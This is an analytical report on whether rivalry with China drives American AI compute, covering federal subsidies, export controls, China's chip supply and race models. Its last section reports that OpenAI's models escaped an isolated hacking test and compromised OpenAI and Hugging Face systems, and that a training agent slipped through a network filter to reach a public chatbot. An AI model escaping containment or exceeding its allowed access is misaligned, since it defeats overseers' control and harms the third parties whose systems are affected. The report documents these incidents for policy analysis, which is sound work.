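In Ohio the federal government contributed land, permits and an arrangement with Japan. The site, a former uranium enrichment plant, was one of 16 federal sites the Department of Energy had listed for possible data centres (CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*). The department leases the land to a company linked to SB Energy, which pays for the power infrastructure and faster site cleanup. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power under a trade and investment agreement with the United States (U.S. Department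 of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited Trump's trade policies for the money (EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio*). Japan had pledged $550 billion of investment in total.

The table gives examples of each kind of support.

| Support | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Faster federal review for the Ohio campus | No direct spending |
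| Land | Former uranium plants in Ohio and Kentucky | Leases to developers |
| Power | Gas plants for the Ohio campus | $33.3 billion, from Japan |
| Loans | Transmission lines for the utility AEP, and restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island | $2.6 billion |
| Purchases | Pentagon contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $0.8 billion |
| Tariffs | Exemption for computers and chips from the tariffs of April 2025 | Lost revenue, no spending |
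| Exports | Limits on chip sales to China, and promotion of sales to allies | No direct spending |

The loans and purchases come to $3.4 billion, or about 0.5% of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Adding the Japanese money raises the total to 5.6%, though the developers will spend that money over several years. The table leaves out smaller programmes, the tax breaks that many states offer, and a 2025 tax law that lets any company deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Compared with the earlier rules for 2026, that deduction is worth about 2% of a chip's price to a profitable company, or at most about $13 billion on a $650 billion budget. The law is not specific to AI, so Congress did not need a race with China to pass it.

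Faster permits could be worth more than the loans. Abilene has about 400,000 chips, which would earn about $11.6 billion a year in rent at $3.30 per chip-hour, the low end of prices for long contracts in 2025. Opening a site of that size a year early would bring forward that much revenue, before running costs. The Permitting Council (2026) announced that the Ohio campus was the first computing project to get a coordinated federal permitting timetable under the FAST-41 programme. The programme sets deadlines for agencies but does not waive their reviews, so nobody can yet say how much time it will save.

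State governments can also slow construction by withholding permits for data-centre power plants, which limits what a federal race policy can achieve. In November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines for the Shackelford campus after a two-month pause in these permits. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until the state adopted new safeguards, according to Thomas (2026) in the *Cleanview Newsletter*.

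Governments once owned a much larger share of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which covers about 500 systems, reports that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance. Governments kept buying, but the performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift towards companies is too large to fit an arms race in which governments buy the hardware.

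### The security dilemma

Rival states can drive each other to build more even if neither wants to attack. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, a neighbour unsure of its intentions also arms, and the first state feels less safe than before.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI compute clearly meets the second condition. The same chips can answer customers' questions, search for weaknesses in a rival's networks or train a military planning system, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show which of these they are doing. Whether AI favours attack is much less certain, because a model that finds software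 flaws also helps defenders fix them.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents the dilemma as a causal diagram. In the diagram, a rival's growing AI power leads a government to invest in chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. The rival sees the extra capacity as a greater threat and invests in turn. Shortages and construction delays slow both sides, so growth follows an S-shaped curve. Each side may also try to damage the other's supply, for instance by attacking its data centres. The diagram helps trace how these parts could fit together, but it contains no measurements. It also assumes that AI will lead to strategic competition, so it cannot be evidence that such competition is driving purchases.

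### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which focuses on safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

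A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. But the team also loses δ whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

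s = μ/(ne)

or when safety reaches its maximum of 1.

Now suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e

again with a maximum of 1. The table gives the average probability of disaster from these formulas when μ is 1.

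| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with more teams, more enmity between them and, to the researchers' surprise, more information, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to take risks. The risk falls when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. When μ, which measures the relative importance of skill, is 4, five fully hostile teams have a 20% risk without information and 45% with it.

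The model has little direct bearing on compute, because it has no prices or budgets and teams get their capability by chance. One could add compute by assuming that chips increase the leader's advantage, Δ. A larger lead would then allow more safety. But if the rival bought enough chips to keep Δ the same, both sides would have spent more without changing the risk.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for a race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to reach human level, perhaps by 2027, soon automate AI research, and become far more capable than people within about a year. He argued that a lead of even a year or two could then be decisive in war, as in the Gulf War of 1991, when better technology let the American-led coalition defeat a large army with few losses. He warned that China could catch up by stealing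 models and by building power plants faster than the United States.

He concluded that the United States should keep its data centres at home, protect its laboratories from spies and build as quickly as it can. He thought a single training cluster might cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous moment. The formula s = Δ/e supports this argument, as long as American spending widens the lead.

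That condition is doubtful. In December 2026, China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. American companies may have a longer lead with models they have not released, but better methods spread quickly through publications, staff changing employers and theft. If a rival can copy the methods, extra chips give a smaller lead than one would expect from their number.

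*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make winning the race so valuable also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeds. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of its AI, and a successful one would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy.

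They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. The difference depends on how dangerous a race is. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing or disaster 0, and mutual restraint 0.8, and that any race has a probability r of ending in disaster. Two racers have equal chances of winning. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then

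value of holding back = 0.8p

value of racing = (1 − r)(1 + p)/2

If r is 10%, racing is better even when p is 100%, but if r is 40%, holding back is better once p exceeds 60%. People who agree about China's intentions can therefore disagree about racing if they disagree about the risk of disaster. Even when that risk is 40%, a country that expects its rival to cheat should race, so people who think the risk is high also need a way to verify restraint.

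Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that the race exists in the form Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Chinese policy focused more on using AI throughout the economy. But if American leaders act as though China is racing for a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too.

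His argument can hold even if China is interested in AGI, which DeepSeek names as its goal. It depends on whether the Chinese government would fund a race that it did not think the United States had started. That cannot be determined from American purchases alone, but they can show how much the United States has spent because of China.

### Which purchases depended on rivalry with China

The Abilene data center would almost certainly exist without the White House announcement of Stargate. Land clearing began by May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement, when Joe Biden was still president. Officials were already talking about competition with China, so the timing alone does not rule out that this competition influenced the project. But the government did not buy the chips, and OpenAI already needed more compute for its research and for ChatGPT's users.

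Other companies have also taken over sites that OpenAI gave up. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft also took over a lease in Norway. Companies apparently wanted the capacity whether or not it belonged to a national project.

Stargate also did not push the largest data centres far above the earlier trend. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Colossus had 200,000 chips of about the H100's speed in March 2025. Twenty months of growth at that rate gives about 920,000 H100-equivalents, and Stargate's Abilene site has 1.02 million. Abilene is the third-largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI knows of. The two larger ones, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and the Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic,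 are not part of Stargate.

The United States also has far more compute than it would need to match China. In Pilz and colleagues' data, it had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported that China had three of the 60 largest sites in August 2026. If American buyers had added one chip for every Chinese one, responding to China would explain only a fifth of the American total. It could explain the whole total only if they wanted five chips for every Chinese one. A government that believed in a decisive advantage might want such a margin, but the companies that paid for the chips have mostly given other reasons for buying them.

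OpenAI, for example, explained the Ohio lease by citing its "long-term needs for frontier training", growing demand for its products, and its desire to keep its lead as a research laboratory. It did not mention China. Company statements are weak evidence of motive, but OpenAI had little reason to hide a patriotic motive from an administration that was leasing part of the site.

Ohio is still the best candidate for a place where rivalry added compute. Without the federal land and the Japanese money for power, OpenAI might have built less there, or built later somewhere else. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) describes a government offer of another former uranium plant, in Kentucky, for a data-centre campus with more than $100 billion of private investment. Some of this capacity would otherwise have been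 built on private land. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio will rely largely on existing power infrastructure, so even there the gas plants matter mainly for later phases.

Some policies mostly change where companies build. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains, an export rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 would have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Such a rule can raise America's share of the world's compute without increasing the total. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

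Rivalry with China therefore probably explains only a few per cent of the American compute installed by late 2026, mainly in government laboratories and in projects that got power or permits sooner. This estimate is a judgement based on dates, owners and sums of money, since nobody can observe what the same companies would have built without a Chinese competitor. Rivalry between American companies has probably added much more, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would still compete for customers and for AGI if China had no AI industry.

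The share could grow after 2028, when the sites with the most federal help begin to open. Ohio's 8 gigawatts would exceed the 5 to 6 gigawatts that forecasters expected OpenAI to have in total at the end of 2026. Fear of China may also have a larger effect by giving politicians a reason not to restrict the companies, though this can't be measured by counting chips. If the United States would otherwise have limited large training runs or new data centres, then some of the compute that companies bought for commercial reasons also depended on the rivalry.

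## Export controls and China's compute

Competition with China has probably added only a little to American compute, but it has left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have. To stay ahead, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022. The restrictions also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which could increase the world's compute in the long run.

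### How the rules have changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its first rule banned chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections of its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these chips before BIS banned them too.

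Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but very fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. This figure understates their value because running a model depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for that purpose.

| Date | Change in US policy | Products |
|---|---|---|
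| October 2022 | Ban on the fastest chips and the equipment to make them | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | Ban on the versions with slower connections | A800, H800 |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory | Memory for Chinese AI chips |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of chips designed for China | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 |
| July 2025 | End of that halt | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences, with a 25% tariff | H200 |
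| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Advanced chips in general |

Factors other than rivalry also influenced these decisions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to H200 sales in late 2025 after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with China.

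The Chinese government was also limiting imports itself. In 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). The H200 had a similar reception, and in July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

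In early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). That number may be too high, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October, or about 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. If the stockpile is that large, most of it must have reached Hong Kong some other way. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why. The US still bans exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

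### Renting chips abroad

The earlier controls covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent banned chips in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS described the aim of the November 2026 rule as preventing companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is

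trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 16,000 units, and the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The limit is less than a thousandth of the size of the Stargate site in Abilene. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally withdrew most of the January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports worldwide.

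China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's estimate covers chips delivered up to about the end of 2025. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
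|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, China's share falls to 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China 11%, measured by electrical power. The 10% and 14% figures therefore differ mostly because the higher one includes chips outside China that Chinese companies use.

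A second writer at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got 2.8 million. The two writers compared numbers only after finishing, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork and thinks both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Official Chinese figures provide another check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a total of 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) for June 2025, using 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so the total is the equivalent of roughly 800,000 H100s. A later government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, gives 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of the year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, it is the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But capacity would then have doubled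 in six months, so the two official figures may not cover the same data centres.

Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of estimates of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Including undetected cases, Epoch AI estimates a total of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

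### Why China cannot yet make enough chips

Chinese manufacturers look stronger by chip count than by computing power. They shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped 812,000 of those, but its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

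The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chip output is likely to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses assumptions meant to be generous to Huawei and projects that the company will make five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025. Even so, Huawei's output would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's because Nvidia's would grow faster.

Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and Huawei depended on imports from South Korea. Rhodium Group notes that the press reported the planned memory ban six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile. Once that runs out, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory or find a way around the ban. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

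Processors are also difficult for China to make. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, prints fine patterns with older machines in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect. The share of usable Ascend chips on SMIC's production line had reportedly risen from 20% to 40% by early 2025, doubling the output from the same number of wafers. The Dutch and Japanese makers of the machines could still service them at that time, which Rhodium considered a serious gap in the controls.

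Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

### Company budgets and state support

China's largest technology companies spend far less than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Tencent's capital expenditure was 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. If a third of Alibaba's plan is counted, the three companies' total is about $50 billion a year, or 8% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

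Spending has probably risen since those plans were made. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally. At list prices, the cards would cost over $35 billion.

China's AI companies have less AI revenue to spend on compute than their US rivals. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

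The Chinese government helps domestic chipmakers mainly by making their chips cheaper to use and guaranteeing them customers. Chinese chips need considerably more electricity for the same work, as Anthropic noted in a 2025 submission to the US government. In response, several provinces, including Inner Mongolia, cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

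The Chinese government had to withdraw demands that companies train models on domestic chips, because the chips were not good enough (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*). In July 2026, according to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

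### Less compute for Chinese developers

The controls have made compute scarcer in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers there wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Tencent, which told investors in November 2025 that its capital expenditure would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.

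It is harder to say how much of the gap with the United States comes from the controls. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027" estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together these imply

relative compute = (1/4) × (1/1.6) = 0.16

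Epoch AI's shares of 10% for China and 72% for America give a similar ratio, 0.14. On these figures, smaller budgets reduce China's compute fourfold relative to America's, and the controls reduce it by a further factor of 1.6. If the controls affected only prices, removing them would have raised China's compute from about a sixth of America's to a quarter.

That probably understates the effect, because Tencent's case shows that the controls also reduce budgets. The 60% was a tentative estimate from 2025, and prices have since risen sharply, though Beijing's own import limits account for some of that rise.

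Export controls have affected Chinese models less than Chinese compute. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the leading closed models. Efficient methods help, as DeepSeek showed, and Chinese labs can learn from American companies' published research and models. A shortage of chips may matter more for serving customers than for catching up on benchmarks, because the compute needed for each answer can't be copied.

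### More investment in Chinese chips

Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chip production has grown faster as American controls have tightened, and that scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models.

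Timing alone does not prove that the controls caused this growth. Demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide in those years, and China had made semiconductor self-sufficiency a national goal long before 2022. But the controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor from much of its home market, and Chinese companies probably would not have bought so many Ascends if they could have freely ordered H100s. According to Rhodium, American policymakers had by early 2025 accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the policy.

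Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence, because Washington had relaxed its ban on that chip. Beijing was holding back the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. They equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 700,000 for all the Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips that China had acquired, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Even if the true stockpile is only 100,000, Beijing chose less compute now to protect future suppliers. Years of unpredictable American rules gave it good reason to, since BIS could ban the H200 again at any time.

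The controls have probably moved compute between countries more than they have reduced the world's total. TSMC's production is limited and demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it cannot sell in China. The extra Chinese production prompted by the controls is small, because all Chinese-made AI chips make up about 4.5% of the world total and the controls can have caused only part of that. Some early Ascend chips also used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea that could have gone into other companies' chips. A lasting increase would have to come from new Chinese factories, and memory supply will limit their output for several years.

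### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2025 Xi had told the Politburo to keep AI development focused on applications and to make the country self-reliant in chips and basic software. Neither he nor the plan set a date for reaching AGI.

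The Chinese company DeepSeek names AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's spending plan is therefore consistent with an AGI race as well as with a growing cloud business.

Official views may also be changing. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay suggests that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but it is weak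 evidence for a race because they could respond either by seeking limits or by deciding that China must build it first.

Analysts disagree about how to read such signs. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who called the race a dangerous fiction, gives weight to the policy documents. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a wider contest between two economic and political systems, in which having the best model is only one part. The AI Futures Project expected a race. In its scenario, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and continues until a single national project has 10% of the world's compute, or two-thirds of China's.

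Events so far give little support to that last forecast. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The H200s that Beijing allowed in went to several internet companies in lots of about 10,000. A government in a hurry to build AGI would more likely have imported every chip it could and put them in one place. A secret project is possible, but one with two-thirds of China's chips would leave ByteDance and Alibaba visibly short of compute for their customers.

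China's behaviour under the controls may, however, reflect its limited compute rather than its aims. A country with a tenth of the world's compute might emphasise applications because it cannot win a race on scale, and might build up its own chip industry to compete later. This explanation accounts well for the policy documents but less well for the H200 decision, since Beijing could have had more compute and declined it. On the evidence to December 2026, the Chinese government was seeking wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers, while some of its companies pursued AGI with commercial budgets. The government's priorities could change quickly if leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

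### What American arguments assume

Beliefs about China support two American policies, one of which is to limit China's compute. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American dominance in AI depends on a continued advantage in compute. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the January 2025 export-control rule as an attempt to keep China from reaching "escape velocity" in the AI race. AI Futures Project argued that spending a few hundred million dollars on enforcement, far less than new data centres cost, could decide the race, though it would prefer both countries to stop racing.

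The other policy is to build more compute at home and avoid restricting the companies that build it. The case for this policy depends more on what China wants than the case for export controls does. Export controls could still be worthwhile if China were not seeking AGI, because the chips also have military uses. But the claim that the United States must not slow down makes sense only if a rival would use the time to get ahead.

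If the United States is wrong to believe that China is racing to build AGI, most American data centres would still have a commercial purpose, but the country would have rejected safety measures to win a race that China wasn't in. It might also provoke China into racing, as the security dilemma predicts. Conversely, if the United States relaxed because Chinese plans focus on applications, and China then concentrated its chips on AGI, Washington might be slow to notice.

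The compute gap gives some protection against that second mistake. Suppose the United States stopped adding chips altogether while China tripled its stock every year, as the whole world did in 2025. With shares of 72% and 10%, China would draw level after

ln(7.2) / ln(3) = 1.8 years

Chinese factories could not come close to tripling the country's stock of chips each year, so in practice closing the gap would take longer unless other countries kept supplying chips. But even a sevenfold lead in chips does little to stop a rival from copying models and methods.

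## Pauses, pacing proposals and falling share prices in late 2026

A business-as-usual forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and no financial collapse. Milder versions of both occurred in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI halted some of its training twice, Anthropic put off its next large pretraining run, and AI shares fell sharply. If these events invalidated the forecast for compute, we would expect companies to have bought fewer chips or planned to buy fewer.

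Many people inside the industry wanted a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier". Unlike a pause, which stops development and later restarts it, pacing means choosing a speed and slowing down when safeguards fall behind, as Leicht explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice.

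| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI's first pause | Some training | OpenAI, by choice |
| September | US-China incident hotline | Nothing | Neither country's developers |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and research | Nobody unless it passes |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's second pause | Training, testing and tool use by its best models | OpenAI, by choice |
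| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nothing directly | Six companies, but not legally |
| 22 November | Pachocki's common limits | Pretraining below an agreed loss | Nobody yet |
| 30 November | Amodei's outline for legislation | Training, release and research use of new models | Nobody unless it passes |
| November to January | Anthropic's delay | The start of one pretraining run | Anthropic, by choice |

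Only the ban would be likely to cut American chip purchases, because it would make the most ambitious uses of the chips illegal.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's own models. They escaped their isolated environment during an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 7 August OpenAI also said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

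Accounts differ on when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026), describes a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites both the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as signs of growing risk. The company still released Astra later in the year.

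The second pause began with a training run in which an agent worked on search tasks. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI abandoned that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which those models used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running.

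The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and frontier training now has no live internet access. At the $50 billion a year that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, 11 days of compute cost about $1.5 billion. If half of that was for research and training, as in 2025, the pause idled less than $750 million of compute, because weaker models were exempt. OpenAI rents its chips on long contracts, so it probably saved little or nothing by leaving them unused.

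OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company can interrupt its most important work while rivals carry on, which would not be expected under a strict version of the race argument. But losing 11 days matters little when competitors are months apart. The pauses also gave OpenAI no reason to doubt scaling. It stopped because it could not reliably contain its models, and containment would matter more with more capable models.

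### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the proposal on evaluators without waiting for other companies.

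In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

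*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is still running smaller experiments during the delay, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for capabilities research. It continues to sell its existing models.

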